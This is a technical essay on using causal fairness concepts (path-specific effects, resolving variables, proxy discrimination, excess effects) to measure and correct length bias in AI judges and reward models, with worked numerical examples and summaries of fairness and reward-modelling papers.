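To calculate a path-specific effect, an auditor works through the causal graph from the attribute to the score and gives every variable two values. The first is its value at the old length. The second responds to the new length only along the chosen routes, so an arrow on a chosen route passes on the new value and every other arrow passes on the old one. For a set of routes π, the effect is

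E[S(new length along π, old length elsewhere)] − E[S(old length everywhere)].

This is the natural direct effect if π contains only the arrow from length to score, and the total effect if π contains every route.

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect along forbidden causal routes. In one of their examples, an applicant's gender could influence a construction firm's hiring decision directly, through the number of children the applicant has, or through a strength test. Nabi and Shpitser object to the first two routes but accept the third, because the work requires strength. The same test would be hard to justify for an accounting job. They fit a predictive model while constraining the average effect along the forbidden routes to a narrow range.

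The average effect can be zero even when individuals are affected, because their effects can cancel out. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) therefore applies the condition to each person. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had their sensitive attribute been different along the unfair routes.

The strictest version of this definition, from *Counterfactual Fairness*, forbids every route. The simplest way to satisfy it is to use only variables that the attribute doesn't affect. In the running example, this again leaves only the noise in C (the number of needed points covered).

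Hiding the attribute from the judge doesn't achieve this, as an insurance example in the same paper shows. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that knows only the color of the car overcharges members of that race, while one that also knows their race can adjust for their preference for red. Similarly, a judge has to know an answer's length to tell whether it covers many points for its length.

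### Four routes from length to the score

Length can affect a judge's score by at least four routes:

- Length → needed points covered → score
- Length → reader's time → score
- Length → impression of effort → score
- Length → score, a raw response to length

Judges 1 and 2 both add 0.5 for every hundred words, in addition to the credit they give for needed points. Suppose this 0.5 consists of −0.5 for the reader's time, +0.7 for an impression of effort and +0.3 for length itself. The table gives the effect of a hundred extra words along each route and shows which routes are allowed under each of two quality standards.

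| Route | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Reference article | Quick chat reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed points | +2.0 | +1.0 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reader's time | −0.5 | −0.5 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Impression of effort | +0.7 | +0.7 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Raw response to length | +0.3 | +0.3 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sum of forbidden effects, either judge | | | +0.5 | +1.0 |

Readers of a reference article look up the part they need and skip the rest, so a standard for such articles might count only coverage, 2C. Someone who asks a chatbot a quick question has to read the whole reply, so the standard from the running example, 2C − 0.5L, suits that case by also counting the reader's time. The forbidden effect is twice as large under 2C − 0.5L as under 2C, although the judges and the answers are the same. A third standard, the preferences of chat users, might even allow the route through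 effort if users like to feel that the chatbot took trouble over their question. The forbidden effect would then be only +0.3.

Researchers who study discrimination face the same choice. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, when the university admitted 44.3% of male applicants and 34.6% of female applicants. Each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but more women applied to the most selective departments. Chiappa and Gillam regard the route through choice of department as fair. Loftus and colleagues reply that one can still call the outcome unfair, because upbringing and social expectations shaped those choices. More admissions data wouldn't settle the disagreement. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) leaves the choice of which routes to forbid to policymakers, legal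 experts, bioethicists or the public. For an AI judge, the choice belongs to whoever sets the quality standard.

### Correcting only the forbidden part

Once Nabi and Shpitser have fitted their constrained model, they predict each new case by averaging over the variables that the forbidden routes affect. This discards everything those variables reveal about the individual. Chiappa and Gillam's method keeps most of that information. It has three steps:

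1. Fit an equation for each variable in the causal graph.
2. For a particular case, work out the noise in each equation, meaning how far the variable is from its expected value.
3. Recalculate the outcome with the attribute set to a baseline value along the forbidden routes, keeping the noise and the allowed effects as they were.

Suppose an auditor corrects Judge 1 under the chat standard with a baseline of 200 words. The forbidden routes add 1.0 per hundred words, so the auditor subtracts 1.0 from the score of a 300-word answer, which is 100 words over the baseline. The last column shows what happens if every route is forbidden.

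| Answer | Judge 1's score | Effort and raw response corrected | All four routes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, 3 points | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 300 words, 4 points | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7 |
| 300 words, 5 points | 11.5 | 10.5 | 9 |

The scores in the third column are 2 above true quality in every row, so they rank the answers correctly. In the last column, long and short answers tie on average, although the long ones are better by an average of 1.5. If the impression of effort also depended on something other than length, such as careful wording, the method would leave that part in the score.

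Chiappa and Gillam tested the method on a version of the Berkeley data that they had altered to discriminate against women. A model that used both sex and department predicted 71.6% of decisions correctly, and one that used only department predicted 67.9%. Their corrected model reached 67.1%, so it lost little of the legitimate information. On income data, Nabi and Shpitser's constrained model was 72% accurate, compared with 82% without the constraint. Chiappa and Gillam's method was about 80% accurate at one stage of training, but further training reduced this to 74%, no better than a classifier that ignores its input.

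The correction is only as accurate as the fitted equations. If an equation leaves out part of the attribute's effect, that part ends up in the estimated noise, and the method preserves it. A correction for length could fail in this way if its equation had the impression of effort rising in a straight line with length, when the impression levels off after a few hundred words. It would then subtract too much from the longest answers.

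### Coverage as a recanting witness

The four-route graph has no arrow from coverage to the impression of effort, but an answer that makes more points probably also looks like more work. With that arrow added, coverage affects the score both directly, which is allowed, and through the impression of effort, which is forbidden. To isolate the forbidden route, we would have to know how the judge would score an answer that covers the same points as its short version but gives the same impression of effort as its long version.

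A variable in this position is called a recanting witness. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) explains the name: the variable has to behave as if the attribute had its new value for one route, but "changes the story" and behaves as if the attribute had its old value for another. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) gives the general result, which Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005. In a graph with no hidden variables and independent noise, the data determine a path-specific effect if and only if it has no recanting witness. If it has one, two causal models can imply the same data and the same outcome for every intervention, yet give different values for the effect.

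If a judge added its credit for points covered to its credit for apparent effort, an auditor could still estimate the two averages separately. This becomes difficult when the two interact. Suppose a judge adds 1 to the score of answers that look diligent but miss the key point. Half of short answers cover the key point, and 80% of long ones do. An answer looks diligent 80% of the time if it covers the key point and 20% of the time if it doesn't.

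The forbidden effect through coverage then depends on how many answers gain the key point when lengthened. The short version of each of these answers misses the point, so it qualifies for the bonus, and giving it the look of the long version raises its chance of the bonus by 60 percentage points. If lengthening never loses the key point, 30% of answers gain it and the effect is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 points. If instead 50% gain it and 20% lose it, coverage still rises to 80%, but the effect is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 points. An auditor who sees only one version of each answer can't tell which case holds.

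*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) studies a graph of this shape. In the terms used here, the data determine the effect of the raw response and the effect through an impression of effort that doesn't depend on coverage, but only the sum of the two effects through coverage. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) sets out assumptions under which researchers can estimate the effect along the route that avoids the witness, and *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) develops ways to do so when some common causes are unmeasured.

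When the data don't determine a forbidden effect, the remedies Nabi and Shpitser suggest include measuring the hidden common cause, if one is responsible, and estimating the combined effect of a larger set of routes. The second remedy requires that all the routes push the outcome in the same direction. A padding test under the chat standard fails this condition, because the allowed penalty for the reader's time offsets part of the forbidden effects. The test gives +0.5 for Judge 1, half of the true forbidden effect. Nabi and Shpitser reject deleting arrows from the graph until the effect can be calculated, which they call "redefining success".

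The third remedy is to report bounds. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, consider every causal model that fits both the graph and the data, and find the smallest and largest effects among them. Their method needs a known graph, but Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, also handle cases where several graphs fit the data. In the example above, the bounds are 0.18 and 0.30, which establishes that the judge over-rewards apparent effort.

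An auditor of an AI judge can sometimes narrow the bounds by experiment. They can lengthen the answers, check both versions for the key point, and count how many gain it, which settles the example. Measuring the effect directly is harder because it requires an answer that makes three points but looks as if it makes five, and an editor may be unable to write one.

### Whether forbidding a route makes a judge worse

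Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, studied yes-or-no decisions with a limited number of places, such as college admissions. They assumed that everyone with a stake in the decisions wants students who will graduate, and that people differ in how much they also value diversity. They proved that, for almost every distribution of applicants, a policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is worse, by all these people's preferences, than some other policy the college could adopt. The exceptions depend on numerical coincidences.

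They illustrate this with 100,000 simulated applicants, whose race affected their educational opportunities and so their test scores. When they forbade this route, the college had to admit everyone with the same probability. This is because the constraint requires the applicants with the best chance of admission to have the same chance as the average of the people they might have been in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if everyone in it has the maximum, so everyone in the other group has that same best chance. The constraint then gives all remaining applicants the same chance too.

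The argument assumes that changing someone's race could turn any test score into any other. If race shifted every score by the same amount, the college could satisfy the constraint by setting different thresholds for the two groups. Length works this way in the running example, where an extra hundred words adds one point to every answer, so even the strictest version of the constraint leaves the judge some noise to score.

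For a judge whose only goal is accuracy, the disagreement over diversity doesn't arise, and the constraint need not make scores less accurate. A quality standard forbids the routes that don't contribute to quality, so Judge 3, which scores every answer at its true quality, satisfies the constraint without losing accuracy. A college's constraint can reduce accuracy, because the route it forbids may affect the outcome the college cares about. For example, poor schooling may reduce an applicant's chance of graduating.

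Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, calculate how much forbidding each route separately increases prediction error. In their simplest example, the increase from forbidding the direct route is proportional to the square of the attribute's direct effect on the true outcome, so forbidding that route adds no error when the effect is zero. They nevertheless found that fairness and accuracy were almost always in tension on real data about people.

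Forbidding a route does cost accuracy when a judge can't measure content exactly. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, derive the most accurate prediction that has no effect along the forbidden routes, and we can do a simple version of this calculation for a judge. Suppose its count of the needed points, C′, has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, and that lengths and noise vary as in the earlier comparison of the three judges. The most accurate score, apart from a constant, is

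C′ + 0.5L.

These are Judge 2's weights. Because the count is unreliable, the judge gives each counted point only half credit and relies on length for the rest. Its average squared error is 2.0. If length may affect the score only through the judge's count and the proper penalty for the reader's time, the best available score is (4/3)C′ − 0.5L, and the average squared error rises to 2.7. So a weak form of the result also holds for imprecise judges.

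Defenders of fairness constraints can reply that accuracy is not the only aim. Nabi and Shpitser write that in such settings, using information "as effectively as possible" is itself discriminatory. Someone who would repay a loan has grounds to complain if the bank turns them down because of how other members of their group tend to behave, even if using that information makes the bank's predictions more accurate.

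A student who writes a short, complete exam answer can object if an AI judge marks it down because short answers are usually incomplete. The developer of a concise model might object similarly to a leaderboard. In these cases, unlike those where only a chatbot's answer is at stake, forbidding the route protects someone, so some loss of accuracy may be justified.

Where no one has such a claim, the best reason to forbid a route is that writers may learn to pad, which could make the judge less accurate on future answers. Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend stating such goals openly and choosing the policy with the best expected consequences, instead of restricting the policy in advance. For a judge, that would mean measuring accuracy on a set that includes the padded answers it is likely to receive.

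### Allowed routes with the wrong weight

Marking a route as allowed doesn't specify how much influence it should have. Judge 2 gives each needed point a credit of 1 when the point is worth 2. If an auditor removes the forbidden effects of +0.7 and +0.3, Judge 2's score becomes C − 0.5L, and the judge counts as unbiased because no forbidden influence remains. But a hundred extra words, with the points they usually bring, now raise its score by only 0.5. Before the correction, they raised it by 1.5, which is also how much they raise quality.

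The correction still makes Judge 2 more accurate, and it now picks the better answer in 94% of pairs, up from 89%. But all of its remaining mistakes are on pairs where the longer answer is better, and it gets 92% of those right, down from 100%. The correction has replaced a bias towards long answers with a smaller bias towards short ones, which the definition does not detect. A judge that scored answers by 4C − 0.5L would also pass, although it gives far too much credit for coverage.

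Plečko and Bareinboim's definition of a causally fair predictor would catch both errors. It requires that the attribute have no effect on the prediction along the forbidden routes, and the same effect on the prediction as on the true outcome along the allowed ones. The corrected Judge 2 fails this test because its effect through coverage is 1 instead of 2. To apply the definition, an auditor has to measure how much each allowed route contributes to quality. Meeting the definition can also make an imprecise judge less accurate. The judge with the noisy count would have to give every counted point full credit, including those it counted by mistake, and its average squared error would rise from 2.7 to 4.0.

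## Naming the variables that excuse an influence: resolving variables

Assessing every route from length to a score takes a lot of work, because each new variable in a causal graph can add several routes. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) labels variables instead. An auditor names the variables through which an attribute may legitimately act, or those through which it may not, and these labels determine which routes count as bias.

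### Suspecting every route or allowing every route

A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". In university admissions, an applicant's choice of department might be one. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a chain of arrows leads from the attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

A proxy is an observable variable that the attribute influences and that should have no effect on the decision, such as a name that reveals someone's gender. If P is the proxy and S is the score, there is no proxy discrimination when

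P(S | do(P = p)) = P(S | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′.

Here do(P = p) means an intervention that sets the proxy P to the value p. The scores must have the same distribution whichever value the intervention sets.

Kilbertus and colleagues connect these definitions with two opposite presumptions. A skeptic suspects every route unless a resolving variable excuses it. Someone with a benevolent view allows every route unless it passes through a proxy. With coverage of needed points as the resolving variable and bullet points as the proxy, the rules for a judge are:

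- **Skeptical:** length may affect the score only through the needed points an answer covers.
- **Benevolent:** length may affect the score in any way except through bullet points.

An auditor can test the first rule by padding answers and the second by turning prose into bullet points.

The rules differ on every route that the labels don't cover. An extra hundred words changed Judge 1's score by +2.0 through needed points, −0.5 through the reader's time, +0.7 through an impression of effort and +0.3 directly. The skeptical rule forbids the last three, which add up to +0.5. If bullet points account for 0.2 of the +0.7 from the impression of effort, the benevolent rule forbids only that 0.2. The skeptical rule suits a leaderboard, where developers will look for any route that raises their scores. The benevolent rule is more useful for investigating a specific complaint.

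Labeling variables is coarser than labeling routes. If covering more points makes an answer look like hard work, the credit a judge gives for that appearance also passes through coverage, so labeling coverage as resolving excuses it. The auditor no longer has to separate coverage's two effects on the score, which is often impossible with ordinary data, but also can't object to only one of them.

Parity measures can't always detect unresolved discrimination. To prove this, Kilbertus and colleagues reuse the two cases from Hardt and colleagues, in which a bonus for group membership and a score based only on wealth produce identical data. If wealth is a resolving variable, only the case with the bonus has unresolved discrimination.

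### Canceling the effect of a proxy

A judge can satisfy the benevolent rule without ignoring bullet points. Suppose each bulleted list makes an answer look better organized, which adds 0.5 to the score. If the judge also subtracts 0.5 for each list, adding a list doesn't change the score, and the judge still responds to good organization from other sources.

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, points out that this definition clears a judge when the proxy's effects cancel out. The judge's score still depends on bullet points, and an answer with a list of disconnected fragments would lose the 0.5 without having gained it. Kilbertus and colleagues also give a stricter, individual version that requires the score to stay the same when only the proxy changes, and the canceling judge fails it.

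Canceling also requires knowing how much the proxy itself contributes. Suppose lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words, and each extra hundred words brings one more list on average, with random variation of about one list. Each list adds 0.5 to how organized the answer looks, and so does each extra hundred words. If an auditor regresses apparent organization on the number of lists alone, the slope is 0.75, because answers with more lists are also longer. Subtracting 0.75 per list would overcorrect, so adding a list would lower the score by 0.25. Kilbertus and colleagues warn against this kind of correction when the attribute affects both the proxy and the other features.

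Tschantz also objects to the requirement that an attribute influence its proxy. His example is an employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs and selects people willing to gather shopping carts. Good health produces both low healthcare costs and willingness to gather carts, but neither causes the other. Bullet points and length may be related in the same way, if both are habits that a model acquired in training. An auditor who labels only the effects of length would then miss bullet points.

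### Why a judge may need to use length

Kilbertus and colleagues show with a linear example that hiding an attribute can make its unresolved influence harder to remove. In the terms of the running example, let L be length, C the number of needed points covered, and X how thorough the answer looks:

X = aL + bC + noise.

A judge that can't use length directly scores answers by

S = uC + vX,

where u and v are its weights. Coverage is the resolving variable. The derivation has three steps:

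1. Set C to a random value that has nothing to do with length, which cuts the excused route from length to coverage.
2. Substitute the equation for X, which gives S = (u + vb)C + vaL + v × noise.
3. Require that S no longer depend on L, which means va = 0.

Since a isn't zero, v must be zero, so the judge has to ignore apparent thoroughness altogether. This also removes vbC, the part that coverage excuses. If the judge can use length, it can add a term wL to its score. The condition then becomes w + va = 0, so the judge can keep X by setting the weight on length to w = −va.

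With a = 0.5, b = 1 and both weights equal to 1, the original score is 2C + 0.5L plus noise. Apart from the noise, this is Judge 1's score. The correcting term is −0.5L.

| Judge | Score | Effect of 100 extra words at fixed coverage | Credit per needed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses C and X | 2C + 0.5L + noise | +0.5 | 2 |
| Drops X | C | 0 | 1 |
| Uses C, X and length | 2C + noise | 0 | 2 |

The judge that drops X could restore the lost credit by doubling its weight on C, but it couldn't recover the noise in X. That noise stands for everything else that makes an answer look thorough, including things a reader may value, such as careful reasoning. If the judge's count of the needed points is unreliable, dropping X also removes a second source of evidence about them.

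A judge told to ignore length can therefore be more biased than one that uses it. The prompt of Zheng and colleagues tells the judge not to let length influence its evaluation. A judge that obeys by never considering length still gives the long answer an extra 0.5 for looking thorough, whereas one that notices the length and corrects for long answers looking more thorough than they are does not. A better instruction might ask the judge to consider how thorough the answer is for its length, though the derivation doesn't show that a language model would make the right correction. The correction also depends on knowing a, and Kilbertus and colleagues present the theory without experiments.

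### Comparing answers with the same coverage

A statistical version of the same idea requires no causal graph. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders object that methods for removing discrimination usually try to remove the whole gap between groups, even though an acceptable variable such as education may explain part of it. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) defines conditional statistical parity, which requires equal treatment of groups only among people with the same "legitimate" risk factors. For example, courts would have to detain equal shares of black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions.

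For a judge with coverage as the legitimate factor, the condition is

E(S | C = c, L = l) = E(S | C = c).

Long and short answers that cover the same number of needed points must get the same score on average. Unlike independence, this condition lets a judge prefer long answers because they cover more needed points.

The classic case is the 1973 Berkeley admissions data. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give figures for the six largest departments:

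| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| Total | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. To remove the effect of this difference, Freedman and colleagues weight each department's admission rates by its total number of applicants. The average is then 39% for men and 43% for women, so the gap reverses. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) uses the Berkeley data to argue for the same kind of measure, called conditional demographic parity, in discrimination cases.

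The adjustment is justified only if the chosen variable really is resolving. *Fair Enough?* (2023) recommends conditional measures where the mediators are legitimate, and Loftus and colleagues say that conditioning on department makes sense only if the choice of department really affects admission. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) suggests that women may have avoided some departments because of a hostile environment. Department choice would then be a poor excuse for the university as a whole, even if each admissions committee was fair.

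Coverage can also be a poor choice of resolving variable. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that decision makers can game conditional parity by choosing which factors count as legitimate, and recommends leaving that choice to domain experts or legal officers. For example, the owner of a judge that favors long answers could add twenty trivial facts to the list of needed points. Long answers would mention more of these facts, so much of the judge's preference for length would count as credit for coverage.

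### Errors and hidden causes

Conditioning on coverage can also mislead when the label is right but the count is wrong. Suppose a judge scores answers by exactly 2C, so length affects the score only through coverage, and the auditor's count of needed points has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The true number also varies by about one point among answers of the same length, so the best estimate of the true number is halfway between the auditor's count and the average for that length. When two answers have the same count, the longer one probably covers more than the auditor noticed.

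Each extra hundred words raises the average coverage by one point, and so raises the best estimate by half a point. The judge gives two points of credit for each needed point, so among answers with the same count, its score rises by 1 per hundred words. The auditor would report a substantial length bias that doesn't exist. The same error adds 1 to the apparent effect of length for Judge 3, which scores answers by 2C − 0.5L. Judge 3 would seem to add 0.5 per hundred words, when it actually subtracts 0.5.

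A hidden common cause of coverage and the score can produce the opposite error. Suppose the noise in C is the writer's skill, and a judge scores answers by 2C plus 1 for each unit of skill, because it rewards the smooth prose of skilled writers. A skilled writer covers a given number of points in fewer words. Among answers with equal coverage, each extra hundred words therefore goes with one unit less skill and a score lower by 1. The judge looks biased against length, although padding an answer wouldn't change its score.

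Kilbertus's thesis gives methods for calculating how unfair a supposedly fair predictor could be, given hidden common causes of up to a stated strength. For a judge, the padding test is often simpler. The padded and original versions have the same writer and, if the edit worked, the same true coverage, so neither the auditor's miscounting nor the writer's skill can cause a difference in their scores.

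### Training a reward model from a list of good attributes

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, build something like the skeptical rule into training. Their method, Crome, asks a language model for five attributes that determine the quality of an answer to a particular question. It then creates two kinds of training pair:

- In causal pairs, a language model improves a rejected answer or worsens a chosen one on a single listed attribute, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.
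- In neutral pairs, two answers appear with an unrelated question, and the reward model learns to score them equally, since neither is any use.

The researchers began with about 60,000 pairs, in the style of human preference data, from the UltraFeedback data set. They added only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about, making the training set about 3.5 times its original size. The table compares the resulting model with an ordinary one and with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers taken from other questions. All three use Gemma-2-9B and the Bradley-Terry formula.

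| Accuracy | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat questions | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| RewardBench, safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Reworded and altered versions of RewardBench | 61.5% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6% | 74.8% | 74.0% |

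Crome's largest advantage over RRM was in safety, and it did worse than RRM on the difficult chat questions. The results on altered prompts and answers are good evidence that Crome relies less on superficial features in general. None of these figures isolates the influence of length, so they don't show whether Crome gives length the right amount of credit.

The method assumes that the true reward depends only on the question and the listed attributes, so once those are fixed, length and formatting make no difference to it. A longer answer can still earn credit for being more complete if completeness is on the list. But if length affects quality in a way that no listed attribute captures, the method treats that effect as spurious.

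Because Crome makes a new list of attributes for each question, the same attribute can be legitimate for one question and not for another. Srivastava and colleagues name formatting as a typical spurious attribute, yet for a request for a table of two causes of global warming, the list includes format with a weight of 0.15, along with conciseness (0.1), accuracy, completeness and clarity. Including format is sensible here, since the user asked for a table.

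The same example shows how hard it is to change one attribute at a time. The prompt asks for mutually exclusive attributes, but in the generated notes, leaving out essential details counts as an improvement in conciseness, even though it would also make the answer less complete. The attempt to make the rejected answer more concise failed the method's check, which requires a clear improvement in the target attribute and no change in the others.

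Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in an idealized model, training on causal pairs recovers the true weights of the listed attributes with little interference from the spurious ones. The proof assumes that changing a listed attribute leaves the spurious ones unchanged. Length doesn't fit this assumption, because making an answer more complete usually makes it longer. The researchers recognize that such features change along with the listed attributes and use the neutral pairs to deal with this.

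Neutral pairs only partly solve the problem. In the paper's example, they train the reward model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. A model that gave every irrelevant answer zero and scored relevant ones by 2C + 0.5L would satisfy every neutral pair, but it would still give relevant answers an extra 0.5 for each hundred words of padding. The causal pairs might correct this, but only if the list includes conciseness or something similar.

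### Learning the list from preferences

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) let the reward model learn the division itself. Their method, CausalRM, splits the model's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. Only the causal part can affect the reward. A second predictor estimates the raters' preferences from the non-causal part, and training changes the representation to make this predictor fail. The two parts together must still contain enough information to reconstruct the original representation.

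On held-out preference pairs, accuracy was 70.1% for mathematics and 72.3% for dialogue, compared with 67.9% and 70.6% for an ordinary reward model. The gains were larger on other data sets, at 2.6 points for both tasks. When the researchers grouped the preferred mathematical answers by length, the average reward had a standard deviation of only 0.03 between groups, while the other reward models tended to give longer answers lower rewards.

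A reward that barely changes with length is a reasonable goal for mathematics if only correctness matters. For advice or explanations, it could mean that the model has stopped rewarding useful detail. Yang and colleagues' length test can't distinguish these cases because it treats length as non-causal from the start.

They also tested a feature that clearly deserves no credit, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", which they put before 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to answers at random, 30% of the time. The ordinary reward model's accuracy on dialogue fell by 11.4 points, to 59.2%, while CausalRM's fell by 1.7 points, to 70.6%.

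The training objective doesn't fully explain this success. The phrase predicts which answer the raters chose, so removing everything predictive from the non-causal part should push the phrase into the causal part. The same would apply to length if careless raters favored long answers. Since preference data don't record the raters' reasons, "causal" here can at best mean causing the raters' choices, and someone still has to decide which of those causes are legitimate.

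### Adding the reader's time to the list

Judge 3 scores every answer at its true quality, 2C − 0.5L, but it has unresolved discrimination if coverage is the only resolving variable. At fixed coverage, a hundred extra words lower its score by 0.5 through their effect on the reader's time. The judge is cleared only if the auditor also names time as a resolving variable.

Naming reading time as a resolving variable can excuse too much. At a constant reading speed, time is proportional to length, so an auditor can describe any response to length as a response to time. Judge 1 adds 0.5 for every hundred words at fixed coverage, and its owner could say that it responds to reading time. The response would be in the wrong direction, but labeling a variable as resolving doesn't specify which direction its influence should take.

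Reading time and length differ slightly in real answers because some prose is harder to read. But if reading time varied by only 0.1 standard deviations among answers of the same length, estimating its separate effect would take about 100 times as many answers as estimating the combined effect with equal precision. A better approach is to change the reader's time without changing the answer. The auditor could tell the judge first that the reader will read every word, and then that the reader will search for one fact and skip the rest. A judge that penalizes length to save the reader's time should penalize it less in the second case.

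Naming quality as the resolving variable doesn't solve the problem. Kilbertus and colleagues note that using the true outcome as the only resolving variable gives a causal counterpart of equalized odds. This works if the outcome causes the features that a predictor uses, as a disease causes its symptoms. But an answer's quality results from its length and coverage. Judge 3 also calculates its score from length and coverage, so no causal path from length to the score passes through quality, even though the score always equals the quality.

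## Comparing the judge with a standard of quality

An auditor can also use quality directly, by measuring how much an attribute changes the quality of an answer and comparing that with how much it changes the judge's score. The excess effect is the difference:

excess effect = effect on the judge's score − effect on quality,

with both effects on the same scale. A judge is biased towards an attribute if the excess effect is positive, and against it if the excess effect is negative. Length may raise a score, but only by as much as it raises quality.

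### Two errors that cancel

In the running example, a hundred extra words raise quality by 1.5. They raise the scores of Judges 1, 2 and 3 by 2.5, 1.5 and 1.5, so the excess effects are 1.0, 0 and 0. An auditor can do the same subtraction for each route:

| Excess effect of 100 extra words | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through needed points | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
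| Direct | 0.5 − (−0.5) = +1 | 0.5 − (−0.5) = +1 | −0.5 − (−0.5) = 0 |
| Total | +1 | 0 | 0 |

This comparison doesn't require classifying in advance which routes from a feature to the judge's score are allowed and which are forbidden. An impression of effort adds nothing to quality, so any credit a judge gives for it is excess.

Judge 2 passes the total test because its two errors cancel on average, but they don't cancel in every answer. Suppose two answers each cover four needed points. The 200-word answer has a quality of 7, and the 400-word answer has a quality of 6. Judge 2 scores them 5 and 6, so it ranks the worse answer higher.

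The cancellation also depends on what writers do with the extra words. If a hundred extra words add p needed points on average, Judge 2's score rises by p + 0.5 and quality rises by 2p − 0.5, so the excess effect is 1 − p. This is zero at the usual rate of one needed point per hundred words, +1 for pure padding, and −0.5 when writers add 1.5 needed points. Judge 1's excess effect is +1 in all these cases. If an auditor reports only a total of zero for Judge 2, that result applies to the distribution of answers audited and may not hold for next year's answers.

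### Putting score and quality on one scale

So far the example has simply stipulated that scores and quality share a scale. Suppose Judge 1 reported half its usual score. It would rank every answer exactly as before, but a hundred words would now raise its score by only 1.25, and its excess effect would be −0.25. The auditor needs a rule for converting one scale into the other, and at least three are reasonable:

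- **Face value.** Use the scores as they are, on the ground that the rubric says what a 7 means.
- **Equal spread.** Stretch or shrink the judge's scores until their standard deviation matches that of quality. Test designers do this, while also matching the averages, under the name linear equating.
- **Equal credit.** Rescale until one extra point of quality, at a fixed length, raises the score by one point.

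With the same spread of lengths and noise as in the earlier comparisons, the total excess effects are:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal spread | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Equal credit | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0 |

Judge 2 goes from unbiased to the most biased of the three. Which rule to use depends on what the scores are for. If a score of 6 decides whether a student passes, taking the scores at face value is the natural choice. If a developer only keeps the highest-scoring answer, doubling all the scores changes nothing, and the judge's weighting of length relative to needed points is what matters. Judge 2 adds as much for a hundred words as for half a needed point, but under the quality standard a hundred words lower an answer's quality by a quarter of what a needed point adds. The equal-credit rule reflects this relative weighting and ignores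 the units, so it suits judges that only rank answers.

### Human preference as the standard

Outside invented examples, someone has to supply the quality scores, and researchers mostly get them from people. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, model the gap between human and AI ratings with a method they call Bridge:

Z_judge = β · Z_human + γ · X.

Z_human is a hidden score for how much people like an answer, and X is a list of features such as length and bold type. β converts the human scale into the judge's scale. γ is what the judge adds or subtracts for each feature among answers that people like equally.

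The method infers the hidden scores from ratings. It first gets the judge's probability of giving each possible rating, either from the model's output probabilities or from 50 sampled verdicts, and converts these probabilities into a single number, Z_judge. It then finds the values of β and γ that best predict the human ratings from Z_judge and the features. In the running example, Judge 2's score equals 0.5Q + 0.75L, so β is 0.5 and γ is 0.75. Dividing γ by β gives 1.5, the equal-credit figure in the table.

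Maia Polo and colleagues applied Bridge to six judges, using about 2,780 rated answers from the benchmark BigGen Bench and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. On both datasets, all six judges gave length less credit than people did. The coefficients for one standard deviation of length ran from −0.39 to −0.83 on BigGen Bench and from −0.54 to −2.05 on the Arena data. However, every judge gave bold type more credit than voters did on the Arena data, by 0.25 to 0.77. On technical questions alone, no gap was statistically significant, though the sample was smaller.

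The length result conflicts with the assumption behind length-controlled AlpacaEval that the judge likes length too much. The coefficient was also negative for GPT-4 Turbo, the judge in that benchmark. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the disagreement to method, because they compared verdicts on individual answers while AlpacaEval's designers compared rankings of whole models.

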